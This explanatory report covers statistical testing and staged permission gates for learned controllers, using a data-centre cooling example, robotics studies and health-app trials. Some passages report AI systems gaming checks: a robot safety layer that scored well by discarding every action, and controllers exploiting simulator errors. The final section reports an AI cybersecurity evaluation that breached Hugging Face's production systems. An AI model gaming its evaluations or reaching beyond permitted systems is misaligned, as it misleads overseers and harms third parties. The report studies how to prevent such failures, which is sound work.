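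| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of live scores | Variance of live minus simulated | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easy starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

To measure how many live trials SureSim saved, the team added trials to a method that used only live results until its interval was as narrow as SureSim's. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the interval for the tomato policy was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the live trials alone. This reduction is useful, but the simulations could hardly replace live testing.

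In the second row, the variance fell by 35%, whereas the equal-variance formula predicts 18% for a correlation of 0.59. This implies that the simulated scores had only about a third of the variance of the live ones. This is probably because the team averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, which happened to reduce their spread by about as much as the best weight would have.

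In the last row, π₀ almost always succeeded from the three easy positions, with an average live score of 0.98. The live results hardly varied, so the simulator had little to predict and its errors only added noise. The same pattern would appear in the hall with a controller that seldom breaches. Paired simulations might well narrow the estimate of its energy savings, but they would probably do little to narrow the estimate of its breach rate, where live trials are most scarce.

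SureSim's guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the paired ones, and the team had to approximate this by filtering a different collection. In the four-position test, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects seem to have been somewhat harder. That pulls the combined estimate about 0.05 below the live average. The hall estimate would also shift away from the live average if the tester combined live days in October with a thousand simulated days in July.

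SureSim's guarantee covers fixed policies but not a learner, because its correction is an average over trials of one policy, and the simulator's error can change each time a learner updates its policy. To apply the method to learning, the tester would have to pair whole live learning runs with whole simulated ones. Forty pairs of ninety-day runs would take one hall almost ten years.

### Looking before the end

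People check the results of live trials as they come in, but an ordinary test's 5% error rate holds only for a single check after a number of trials chosen beforehand. If two controllers are equally good and a tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of wrongly declaring one better is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. A tester who keeps collecting data and checking will eventually find a false difference.

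Sequential tests allow for this in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents the comparison method that Badithela and colleagues cite, a sequential test for trials that either succeed or fail. The tester sets the maximum number of trials and the total risk of a false verdict. A program then spreads that risk evenly over the planned trials and works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. When Snyder and colleagues instead ran a standard fixed-sample test after every trial on simulated data, its rate of false verdicts exceeded the 5% limit.

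The number of trials this saves depends on how much the success rates differ. The team compared two copies of a towel-folding policy, saved at different points in training, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. The sequential test needed only 19 to 23 trials of each to distinguish them. In another comparison, a policy succeeded in 68% of trials in one setting and 59% in a more cluttered one. The test was undecided after 100 trials in each setting, and the team calculated that it would need about 500 if those were the true rates. An undecided test does not show that two controllers are equal. If the hall's operators want to detect a small improvement over the thermostat, they should expect a long trial.

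A successor, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, handles graded scores and is simple enough to work by hand. It treats evidence as a gambler's money. The evidence X starts at 1, and each comparison multiplies it:

new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score))

The stake ξ is between 0 and 1, and the tester must set it before seeing the next result. If the new controller is no better, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check X every day, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the new controller is better.

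In the hall, one comparison might be two neighbouring days, one for each controller, in random order. Suppose the new controller scores 0.5 higher in the first comparison, 0.1 lower in the second, and keeps alternating. With a stake of 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.25 after each higher score and by 0.95 after each lower one. It passes 20 at the 35th comparison, after 70 days. If the differences are larger, the test ends sooner.

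Graded scores can save many trials. On five robot tasks with 500 planned hardware trials, the new method needed 286 trials with partial credit, while the earlier test needed 376 with only success or failure recorded. The hall's tester could score each day by how far the hottest inlet stayed below 27 °C. But a controller can keep a better margin on average and still exceed 27 °C more often, so the tester could learn from this score which controller runs cooler on average, but not which is safer.

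The same betting rule explains why early stopping can't shorten the 299 days. To show that the breach rate is below 1%, the gambler bets each day that there will be no breach. At the highest stake, each clean day multiplies X by only 1/0.99, so X takes 299 clean days to reach its goal of 20, and a single breach reduces it to zero. At half that stake, a breach only halves X, but reaching 20 takes 595 clean days. Breaches can end the test early, but showing that a failure rate is low takes a long time under any rule.

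*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a collection of simulators to predict each live result and sets its bets from those predictions, giving more weight to the simulators that have predicted well so far. Only live results change the evidence, so a bad simulator may waste time but cannot invalidate the interval. The method doesn't need paired simulated and live trials, which suits a hall whose exact conditions are hard to reproduce. With 30 live trials or fewer, its intervals were about a third narrower than those of the methods it was compared with. Like SureSim, it estimates one fixed average.

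### Several candidates at once

A team may want to test several of its simulated candidates live instead of relying on the one that did best in simulation. Twelve versions of the hall's controller make 66 pairs, and dividing a 5% risk equally among them leaves less than 0.08% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer trials. Once the method settles one pair, it passes that pair's share of the risk to the others, and it chooses which policy to run next based on which comparisons look easiest to settle. On some robot data, this halved the number of hardware trials.

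A team can use simulated scores to choose the initial division of the risk, and the guarantee holds even if the scores are wrong, as long as the team fixes that division before the live trials begin. But even a good simulator may save few trials. In a towel-folding test where simulated and real performance had a correlation of 0.89, AnyRank needed 195 trials with the simulated scores and 204 without them.

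The method also leaves policies unranked when the evidence is too weak. After 5,106 evaluations of seven robot policies, it could not separate the top five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. The rankings that a popular robot leaderboard uses always ranked every policy, but the order changed as more data came in. For the hall, a tie among five versions would be a good result, because the operators could choose the one easiest to supervise.

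All these comparisons assume that each candidate stays the same throughout. If the hall's controller updates every night, reaching 20 in the betting test is evidence only that it was better than the thermostat, on average, on at least one day of the test. A controller could do well for two months, pass the test, and then get worse.

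## How to write staged permission gates

A gate is a rule, written before the test starts, that specifies which next step each result permits. Operators need this rule because a statistical test can show that one frozen controller beats the thermostat, but it does not determine what they may do next.

A pass should permit only the next test. After 59 days without a failure, a controller may still fail on 5% of days. At that rate, running it in one room for another 60 days, with an operator watching and the thermostat ready to take over, would mean about three bad days. Installing it in forty halls for a year would mean 730. The 59-day record is good enough only for the smaller step.

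*ARGOS* (2026), which tests three learned controllers for computing services, gives a small example. The simplest did no better than a fixed middle setting in a controlled comparison, so the team left it out of the live trials. The other two ran live for 30 minutes at a time, on the same streams of requests as the fixed setting. The paper claims only that they can work on that testbed, not that services will meet their contracts in general.

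### The fields of a gate

A gate has nine fields. The table lists their values for the gate between frozen control and capped learning in the server hall. In the table, a bad day is any day with a breach or a takeover by the thermostat.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Frozen version 12 has a bad day less than 5% of the time and uses less energy than the thermostat |
| Admissible evidence | Live days in one room from April onwards, paired in random order with thermostat days; no simulated days |
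| Pass rule | No bad day in 72, or exactly one in the first 72 and none in the next 26; 95% interval for the energy saving entirely above zero |
| Step permitted | Three learning runs of 30 days in the same room |
| Exposure cap | 10:00 to 16:00 with an operator present; supply air within 1 °C of the thermostat's choice; one update a night |
| Stop rule | The thermostat takes over at 26 °C; a breach or a third takeover ends the run |
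| Fallback controller | The thermostat, with its present settings |
| Person who decides | The head of hall operations |
| Changes that void a pass | New controller parameters or sensors; 10% more server heat; a simulator error above 0.8 °C |

The evidence field should describe the test as well as name it, because teams use the same name for different tests. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "shadow phase" for a period when a simple rule makes real interventions in a language model's training while a learned controller learns from the results. In the hall's shadow test, only the thermostat's settings take effect.

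A pass rule has to test whether the controller does its job. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a safety layer for simulated robot arms and scored it by how many rule violations it removed. It removed 98 to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding the robot's entire action on most steps, and the robot completed none of its tasks. A hall controller that ran the cooling at full power all day would do equally well on a rule that counted only temperatures, so the rule in the table also requires an energy saving.

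An exposure cap should limit the quantity that causes harm. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested a small policy that drives a simulated robot arm and hands over to a larger one, which needs more compute, when a probe predicts failure. The probe is a small network that reads the small policy's internal activity. The cap allowed handovers on about 5% of an episode's steps, but each handover gave the larger policy at least 30 steps, so the permitted handovers could have filled the episode one and a half times over. The larger policy actually ran on 38% of steps. Chen also set a more useful limit, and would have dropped the claim that the larger policy was used selectively if it had run on more than 50% of steps. In the hall, a cap of five experiments a day would do little to limit exposure if each could last four hours.

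The fallback needs testing too. According to Rawat, the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues returned control to the existing system when it had no safe action left. This works only if the existing system can still recover from that state. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of updates to simulated robots, notes that its simulator restores an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may first have to return to a safe position while in contact with objects. Similarly, hot air stays in the room after the thermostat takes over, so the takeover temperature must leave time for cooling. A takeover can also cause failures. In Chen's experiment, it did so in 10 of the 54 episodes that the small policy would have completed alone.

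The last field, changes that void a pass, is easier to apply if each version changes only one thing. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to dance this way. The team tested each version in simulation, then on hardware with a crane for protection, and moved it to the open floor only after a clean run with the crane. When a version did better or worse, the team had one likely cause to examine. The floor, operator and session also varied between versions, so the team could tell which change had fixed a problem but not how large its effect was.

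The person who decides should not belong to the team that trained the controller, and should sign all nine entries before the test begins.

### Pass, fail and not settled

A trial can end without showing whether a controller is good or bad, so each rule needs a third outcome, "not settled", with its own consequence.

The temperature rule in the table shows why a single bad day should not decide the matter. If the rule simply demanded 59 clean days, a fairly good controller, with a bad day 1% of the time, would pass only 55% of the time. The rule in the table has the same 5% risk of a false pass but divides it between two routes. For a controller that has bad days 5% of the time, and assuming independent days, the chances are:

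72 clean days: 0.95⁷² = 2.5%

one bad day in the first 72, then 26 clean: 72 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁷ = 2.5%

The fairly good controller now passes 76% of the time. After its first bad day, the trial continues to day 98, and the controller fails if it has a second bad day.

A rule with three outcomes can still be incomplete, as Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, found. The study concerns a learner that cannot observe part of the system it controls. Gözel suspected that the learner abandoned good solutions because its exploration noise died away late in training, and predicted that it would keep them if the noise stayed constant. Before testing this, Gözel fixed three categories for a training run, based on its final cost and its gain (how strongly the controller reacts to what it observes):

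- *held the solution*: cost between 0.20 and 0.27, and gain no higher than 5;
- *high gain*: gain above 5 for at least a million steps in a row;
- *diverged*: cost above 0.45.

A verdict required three of the five runs to fall in the same category. None of the five held the solution, so the prediction failed. But three runs didn't fit any category. Their gain rose and then fell almost to zero, while their cost ended well above the good range but below the threshold for divergence. That left only two runs that could be classified, too few for a verdict.

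The gap did little damage, because the prediction required runs to hold the solution and none did. The kind of failure could still have affected the next step, since the plan called for more runs with smaller updates if runs diverged. Gözel ran those as well, and none held the solution either.

The remedy is to define pass and fail exactly and count every other result as "not settled". In the hall, that includes a controller that has no bad days but whose energy saving might be zero, as well as any result nobody anticipated. The plan should be equally exact about what follows a "not settled" result: the thermostat runs the room, no wider deployment goes ahead, and the team may use one extension if the plan already describes it. Without that limit, the team can treat "not settled" as permission to continue indefinitely.

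### The plan for the server hall

Published plans largely agree on the order of stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, starts with offline tests, simulator stress tests and replay, then moves to a shadow test and a canary (a release to a small part of the system). It allows full deployment only after tests of rollback and monitoring. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling in data centres, develops the controller and its safety limits in simulation. It then requires hardware checks and a shadow test before giving the controller supervised control of a non-critical part of the site.

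The plan below differs by separating frozen control from learning and by testing the switch to the thermostat first, because every live stage depends on that switch. The numbers are examples, and another hall would need its own.

| Test | Pass | Fail | A pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument checks | A false reading on every sensor reaches the controller and changes its setting; 20 of 20 switches to the thermostat work within a minute | Any sensor or switch fails | Simulation results count as evidence |
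| Offline simulation | Every inlet below 26.2 °C on 92 summer days and on 92 more that the team has never used; at least 5% less energy | Any inlet above 27 °C, or no energy saving | A 30-day shadow test |
| Shadow test | At most 8 of 8,640 proposals late or outside limits; simulator error no more than 0.8 °C | More than 86 late or outside limits | Frozen control of one room on alternate days; takeover at 26.5 °C |
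| Frozen control | No bad day in 72, or one in the first 72 and none in the next 26; energy interval entirely above zero | Two bad days, or energy interval entirely below zero | Three capped learning runs of 30 days |
| Capped learning | In every run, no breach, at most two takeovers, and no more energy in the last ten days than frozen version 12 would use | A breach, or three takeovers in one run | Learning in one whole hall |
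| Wider learning | 90 days with no breach and at most one takeover per hall per month | Breaches in two halls on the same day | Twice as many halls; each update runs in one hall for a week first |

In every row, a result that neither passes nor fails is not settled. For example, a simulated maximum of 26.5 °C is not settled, given the simulator's known error.

Three learning runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, so the learning stages depend mainly on their caps. The number of halls therefore only doubles at each step, and no update reaches all of them on the same night.

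### A controller that passes simulation and stops at a live gate

Version 12 passes the instrument checks. In simulation, its hottest inlet reaches 26.1 °C and it uses 9% less energy than the thermostat. During the shadow test in March, three proposals arrive late and the simulator is never wrong by more than 0.6 °C. Frozen control starts on 1 April. Because version 12 and the thermostat alternate, its 72 days of control will last until 22 August and include most of the summer.

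On 12 June, about version 12's 37th day in control, one inlet reaches 26.5 °C and the thermostat takes over. The inlet peaks at 26.7 °C and then cools. This is a bad day but not a breach, so version 12 could still succeed under the pass rule.

An engineer then runs the simulator with that day's weather, server load and settings, and it gives 25.4 °C for the moment of the takeover. The error is 1.1 °C. The simulation pass depended on an error of no more than 0.8 °C, so that pass is void. With a margin of 1.1 °C, the simulated limit would be 25.9 °C, and version 12 reached 26.1 °C in simulation. Control of the room returns to the thermostat, version 12 may continue to run as a shadow, and learning does not start.

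Nobody has shown that version 12 is a bad controller. The cause may be a pallet on a floor vent, or the simulator may underestimate the heat from some new servers. In either case, the team has to correct the room or the simulator and go through the simulation gate again. It can use the live data to improve the simulator, but it should not delete 12 June from the record and resume counting at 36 clean days. Almost any bad day can be explained, so a team that removes every explained failure will eventually pass.

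### A pass that an instrument check would have stopped

Good numbers can come from a test in which the controller did nothing. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller meant to keep language-model agents calm when users provoke them. It follows fixed rules and learns nothing, but the fault could affect a learned controller just as easily. A small model rates each message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller then calculates how provocative the message is:

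P = I × max(0, −v)

An insult with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.9 gives P = 0.72. In a practice run, the test program never passed the valence to the controller, so P was zero for every message and the calming response never started. The run still met its criteria because the complete system also had calmer standing instructions, a more modest self-description and less random wording, which together were enough to beat the plain model.

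Sharma fixed one line of the test program and repeated the run. The calming response now started in all 42 cases where it should have and in none of the 9 neutral ones. Although the pass rule had not worked, the staging exposed the fault in a practice stage on cheaper models, before the expensive runs.

Chen's first probe in *AEGIS* had a similar fault. It read a part of the robot's network whose values did not change during a run. Its predictions were no better than chance, which exposed the problem. Chen moved the probe and added a check that its readings vary from step to step. Sharma's fault produced a good score, which gives nobody a reason to look for a problem. The team should therefore have to check its instruments before a pass counts, not only after a disappointing result.

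For the hall, the tester can add 2 °C to each sensor's reading in turn and confirm that the controller receives the change and adjusts the cooling. Repeating the original readings should return the cooling to its original setting. Without this check, a controller that received a constant 22 °C from one rack might still save energy all through a mild spring, and the fault could go unnoticed.

The test also needs checking. Gözel waited to read the verdict until two control runs had come out as expected, one that had to fail and one that had to hold its solution. The equivalent for the hall is to run the simulation with the thermostat and then with a controller stuck at minimum cooling. If the stuck controller passes, the simulation can't be trusted to fail version 12 when it should.

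### What a small pilot can decide

A go/no-go pilot is a small trial used to decide whether a larger one is worth running. In Chen's pilot, the small policy failed in 41 of 56 starting situations. Handing over when the probe gave a warning rescued 27 of the 41, or 66%. The same amount of help at times chosen without the probe rescued 15%. In the main experiment, the small policy failed in 646 of 700 starting situations, and the rescue rates were 10.1% with the probe and 4.6% without it.

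The pilot correctly showed that the probe's timing helps, but it greatly overestimated how much. Its small size explains only part of the error, since 27 successes in 41 runs give a 95% interval of about 51% to 78%, far above 10%. Chen attributes the difference to an easier set of starting situations in the pilot. This is consistent with the small policy's success rate when acting alone, which was 27% in the pilot and 8% in the main experiment. The larger policy's success rate fell even more, from about 95% in a preliminary survey of tasks to 36% in the main experiment. The pilot's confidence interval did not account for such a change in conditions.

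Chen rightly used the pilot to decide whether to run the larger experiment, and based no main claim on it. A company that had installed the system because of the 66% figure would have been disappointed. In the hall, two good weeks in one room likewise justify running the longer trial, but they aren't enough to estimate the savings across forty halls.

Chen also listed the departures from the original plan. The robot planned 10 actions at a time instead of 50, the probe moved to a different layer, and the main experiment used tasks chosen after the preliminary survey instead of the longer tasks named in the plan. The change of tasks matters most, because the result now provides little evidence about long tasks. A log lets the decision-maker see this, but the result still can't count as a pass under the original plan. If the hall's team starts its frozen run in September instead of April, the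 decision-maker should either sign a narrower claim or treat the result as unsettled.

### Retries

A 5% risk of a false pass applies to one attempt. If a team submits ten controllers that should all fail, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real attempts are seldom independent. Resubmitting the same frozen controller to the same simulated days adds no risk, because the result will be the same. But adjusting it to the days it failed on can raise the risk well above 40%, so the plan includes 92 days the team has never used. Once the team has seen the results for those days, it needs new days for any further attempt.

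Retraining with a different random seed is a particularly easy way to retry a gate. Qin and colleagues found that the best success rate of a single method on one robot task ranged from 23% to 73%, depending only on the seed. If a team retrains until one copy clears a 70% threshold, the result mostly reflects how many seeds the team tried.

Repeats can also happen by accident. Chen's simulator gave slightly different results on different computers, and 212 of the 700 situations had run on more than one. Chen recalculated the result 2,000 times, choosing at random which run to count. Help timed by the probe beat help at other times in every recalculation, but the typical advantage was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the main result. A gate should therefore specify which run counts, usually the first valid one.

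The team still needs a way to try again after a real improvement. It can allot half the remaining risk of wrongly passing a controller to each attempt. The first gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%, so the total stays below 5% however many attempts follow. If the gate requires only clean days and the claim is a bad-day rate below 5%, these attempts need 72, 86 and 99 clean days. A single attempt with the full 5% risk would need 59. The extra days are modest, and they give the team a reason to fix the controller before submitting it again.

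### What gates cost

The strongest objection to the plan is that it takes too long. The shadow test lasts 30 days, frozen control at least 144 and capped learning 90. The company then needs six stages of 90 days to get from one hall to forty, which brings the total to at least 804 days, more than two years. If cooling energy costs €300,000 a year per hall and version 12 really saves 9%, the company loses €90,000 across forty halls for every month of delay. A brief breach that damages nothing may well cost less than that.

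Gates also reject good controllers. In simulation, Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged twelve updates to their robot's skills, and their gate stopped all twelve, although they note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound updates. The harm depends on how long a rejection delays improvement. A hall that put every nightly update through such a gate would reject about 82 sound updates a year, but each rejection would delay improvement by only a night. Rejecting a sound controller after a summer of frozen control could delay it by a year. Relying on rollback instead of the gate would not have been safe, because the detector meant to catch bad updates in service caught nine of twelve.

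Another objection is that teams learn to pass tests rather than do the job. Staging partly addresses this, because a controller that has exploited the simulator's errors gains nothing from them in a real room. But a team can also tune its work to a live gate, especially if the rule leaves something out, as the rule for the robots' safety layer did. Whoever grants permission should look for easy ways to pass without doing the job, and change the rule if they find one.

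The delay is harder to answer, but not every step needs the same gate. The cap can depend on how easily the operators could undo the harm. Suppose the thermostat holds the hottest inlet at 24 °C, and the controller may move the supply air by at most 0.5 °C while an operator is present. The inlet will warm by roughly half a degree, far from a breach, and the thermostat can reverse this within the hour. Learning under that cap could reasonably start straight after the instrument checks, months before version 12 finishes its frozen run. This reasoning does not extend to control at night. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) warns that a bad cooling policy can overheat equipment and interrupt critical services, especially early on, while the learner explores. The cap should therefore be tightest at the start of learning, even for a controller with an excellent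 simulation result.

A tight cap also makes improvement hard to detect. ENERGY STAR estimates savings of up to 4% per degree, so half a degree saves at most 2% of the cooling cost. If the difference between neighbouring days typically varies by 10%, the operators would need about 196 pairs of days, more than a year, for an 80% chance of detecting that saving. Even if the learner starts early and does no harm, the operators may not get enough evidence to widen the cap.

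## Staged permission in health trials and in language-model training

Health researchers have let algorithms learn on people for several years, under limits so strict that a wrong decision usually results in nothing worse than an unwanted phone message. Developers of large language models face a similar choice each time they are about to start or resume a reinforcement-learning run, but a wrong decision in that setting can affect other people's computers. In both fields, someone has had to permit the learning itself as well as a finished controller.

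### HeartSteps begins without a learner

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests physical activity at moments that suit the user. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team prepared a learner to decide when to send a suggestion.

The first trial, V1, had no learner. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.3 to each of 37 healthy but inactive adults. V1 therefore produced the kind of log that off-policy evaluation needs, with both actions tried in many situations and every probability known, while the log from the server hall's thermostat lacks both properties.

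In the second trial, V2, a learner made the same decision for 90 days, this time for people with slightly raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the person's step count in the next 30 minutes. Each participant had a separate learner that had to learn quickly from little data, so the team used V1 to set its starting estimates. If a feature of the situation, such as the person's location, had clearly changed the effect of a suggestion in V1, the learner started with V1's estimate of that change, and its initial uncertainty was the spread among V1's 37 participants. If a feature had shown no clear effect, the learner started at zero with half that spread, so only strong evidence from the new participant could move the estimate far from zero.

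The learner updated its estimates every night. At each decision time it calculated:

p = probability that (benefit now > cost later)

It then sent a suggestion with probability p, kept between 0.1 and 0.8. People tire of suggestions, so the learner also estimated how much a higher "dosage" would reduce future walking. The dosage shrank by 5% at each decision time and rose by 1 whenever the app had sent something.

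Suppose the learner estimates the benefit of a suggestion at 0.10 on its logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the later cost at 0.05. Then p is 69%, and the learner sends a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, p rises to 99%, but the upper limit keeps the probability of sending at 80%.

These limits keep the learner trying both actions, so it can detect when a person's response changes. They also keep the log useful for scoring a new policy later. No single decision needs a weight above 10, because the learner sent suggestions with a probability of at least 0.1.

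The team also built a simulator from V1's data. V1 had lasted only 42 days, so they copied earlier days to fill the remaining 48 for each simulated participant. They tuned the learner on two thirds of the participants and tested it on a simulator built from the other third, then rotated the groups. For 29 of the 37 participants, the learner earned more reward than a simpler one that ignored later negative effects. The simulator calculated steps with the same kind of equation that the learner assumed, which probably made the test easier than real life.

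The simulations also did not settle how much weight to give a participant's own data, rather than V1's, when estimating a suggestion's later negative effects. This setting is important, but the three rounds of tuning produced weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, which range from almost ignoring the participant's data to relying mainly on them. Because the last seven weeks of simulated data were copies, they provided no evidence of how tired of suggestions a person might be by week ten.

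### What eight people revealed

V2 began with a pilot in June 2019. Liao and colleagues report that seven of its first eight participants to use the learner walked more in the half-hours after decision times than they had in their first week, before they had the app. The average gain was 125 steps. This is weak evidence for the learner because there was no comparison group and the app also offered weekly planning and reminders to stop sitting.

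The individual records were more useful because they showed two faults that the average of 125 steps would have hidden. One participant did not respond to suggestions, and the learner's estimate of their benefit fell below zero, but it kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another participant responded strongly at first, and the learner sent many suggestions. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the sending probability did not start to fall until 16 July. The learner's estimate of the suggestions' later negative effects had adjusted too slowly, and V1 could provide the least information about that part of the learner. The team began revising the algorithm.

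In *Did we personalize?* (2023), Ghosh, Kim and colleagues describe the later trial, which had 91 participants and sending probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. In the first week, participants only wore an activity tracker. In the second, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25, and the learner updated its estimates from the results without deciding what to send. The learner began making those decisions in the third week.

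That second week is a shadow test for learning, and engineers could run a similar test in the hall. The thermostat would vary its settings slightly at random, and the learner would update every night, but nobody would apply its proposals. After a month, engineers could see whether the thirty updates had produced sensible policies or increasingly strange ones. They would still not know what happens once the learner collects data under its own settings.

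### Oralytics and the permission to keep updating

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. Participants use an electric toothbrush with sensors. A learning algorithm decides twice a day, an hour before they usually brush, whether to send them an encouraging prompt. A pilot with ten people ran in spring 2023. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main trial enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024, for 70 days each.

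Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their intervention in advance, including any algorithm it uses. The Oralytics team could register how the learner would update, but not the policies it would learn, since those depended on how people brushed. An ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles approved the protocol. The learner then changed its policy every Sunday, and the new versions did not need separate approval.

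This is a practical way to permit continued learning. In the hall, it would mean approving the nightly update rule and its limits once, and requiring a new decision if an engineer changed the rule. It suits a learner whose worst permitted action is harmless, and a single unwanted prompt nearly always is. Nightly cooling policies need tighter caps because any of them could cause a breach.

Another paper by the Oralytics team, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), argues that researchers can validate an online learner only after its trial ends. Until then, they have to protect participants through planning and supervision. The team kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts each person should get, and decided beforehand what the software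 would do when something failed.

| What fails | Fallback | Use in the main trial |
|---|---|---|
| A phone does not receive its new schedule | It follows the last schedule it received | 4 days, 23 or 24 people each day |
| The software cannot build a schedule | It sends each prompt with probability 0.5 | 3 days, 1 to 5 people each day |
| Data for an update are missing or damaged | It stores them but leaves them out of the update | 8 days, 1 person each day |

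The first fallback worked because every morning the software wrote each person's schedule for the next 70 days, even though it expected to replace that schedule the next day. The second is effectively a coin toss, which does no harm here and keeps the data useful for later analysis. Random cooling would be a terrible fallback for the hall. Whoever permits learning should therefore look for a fallback that is safe in that system, rather than assume the simplest one will do.

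The monitoring software sorted problems by severity. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a failure to save data, could harm participants or ruin the results, and the software emailed the engineers about them immediately. It also sent emails about yellow problems, but these were less urgent because they only stopped the learner from learning properly. Green problems had to be recorded accurately so that analysts could allow for them afterwards.

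One yellow problem appeared when more participants joined and the software exceeded its per-minute limit on data requests. A ten-person pilot probably wouldn't have revealed it. In a green problem, part of the system did not wait long enough for the full set of schedules and sent some people blank ones. Clinical staff noticed it on a dashboard, and engineers fixed it the next working day. Even so, another engineering fault made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable. Staff can use this monitoring to check whether the learner is running as planned, but not whether what it learns is right.

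### Had the algorithms learned?

A learner's estimates drift even if its messages have no effect, because people's behaviour is noisy and the learner picks its actions partly at random. A rising line on a chart may therefore look like learning when it is only luck. Ghosh and colleagues test for this by running the trial again in simulation:

1. Choose a pattern that would suggest learning, and count how many participants show it.
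2. Fit a model to each participant's data, then change it so that messages have no effect.
3. Run the learner from the start on these altered participants, 500 times.
4. Compare the real count with the 500 simulated ones.

In HeartSteps, the learner favoured sending suggestions at least 90% of the time, or at most 10% of the time, for 18 of the 63 participants with enough data. However, about a fifth of the simulated trials, in which suggestions had no effect, had a more extreme count.

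The result is different when the two directions are counted separately. In the real trial, the learner consistently favoured sending for 17 people, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials, and consistently disfavoured it for only one, fewer than in any of them. For 13 of these 18 people, the pattern was also rare in reruns of their own data. The learner probably favoured sending because many participants benefit from suggestions. This conclusion is tentative because Ghosh and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and evidence can look stronger than it is if analysts choose how to divide the count after seeing the data.

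The same method can show which information a learner uses. For 39 of 60 people, the HeartSteps learner's estimates consistently depended on how much the person's walking at that time of day had varied over the past week, far more than chance would explain. App use showed no such effect. V1 had not measured app use, and the team had included it on their own judgement, so this result gave them a reason to reconsider including it.

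Trella and colleagues applied the method to Oralytics in 16 situations. In the evening, the learner came to favour prompting people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In the morning, it came to favour not prompting people who brushed almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Both patterns were unlikely to be due to chance. Another apparent pattern probably was due to chance. The learner seemed to learn that morning prompts help people who brush poorly, have received more prompts and have not opened the app, but the estimates looked much the same in simulations where prompts had no effect.

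The two trials give very different amounts of evidence about learning. HeartSteps ran a separate learner for each of its 91 participants, so it provides 91 short learning runs. Oralytics pooled data from its 79 participants to learn one policy, so it provides a single run. The Oralytics team pooled because each participant's 140 decisions were very few to learn from. When they later simulated both designs 500 times, pooling averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing and separate learners averaged 69.4. They concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is small. Separate learners would have given them a much better idea of how often the learning goes wrong.

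Resampling also does not show whether people brushed better than they would have under a fixed rule. That requires a comparison group, and the team planned a randomised trial as the second phase. Hall operators who let version 12 learn under a tight cap could use both methods. Resampling might show within months that the learner had learned something real about the room, while measuring the energy saving would require a longer comparison with the thermostat. Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with people as a cycle of this kind, in which a learner runs, analysts study its data, and a revised learner runs.

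### A simulator in place of animal tests

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms, according to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the simulator to model people with type 1 diabetes. In a closed-loop test, a control algorithm reads the simulated blood sugar and sets the insulin dose.

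Preclinical trials are tests, usually on animals, done before the first trial in people. A good result on virtual patients could therefore support a request to begin a human trial, but it could not replace that trial or permit sale. The simulator only had to be about as informative as an animal test to be useful, which is a much lower standard than predicting what will happen to a particular patient. An algorithm that kept adapting in the patient would need further justification, because simulation would have tested only the versions that arose there.

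### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI led to a breach that reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many research jobs involving Astra remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

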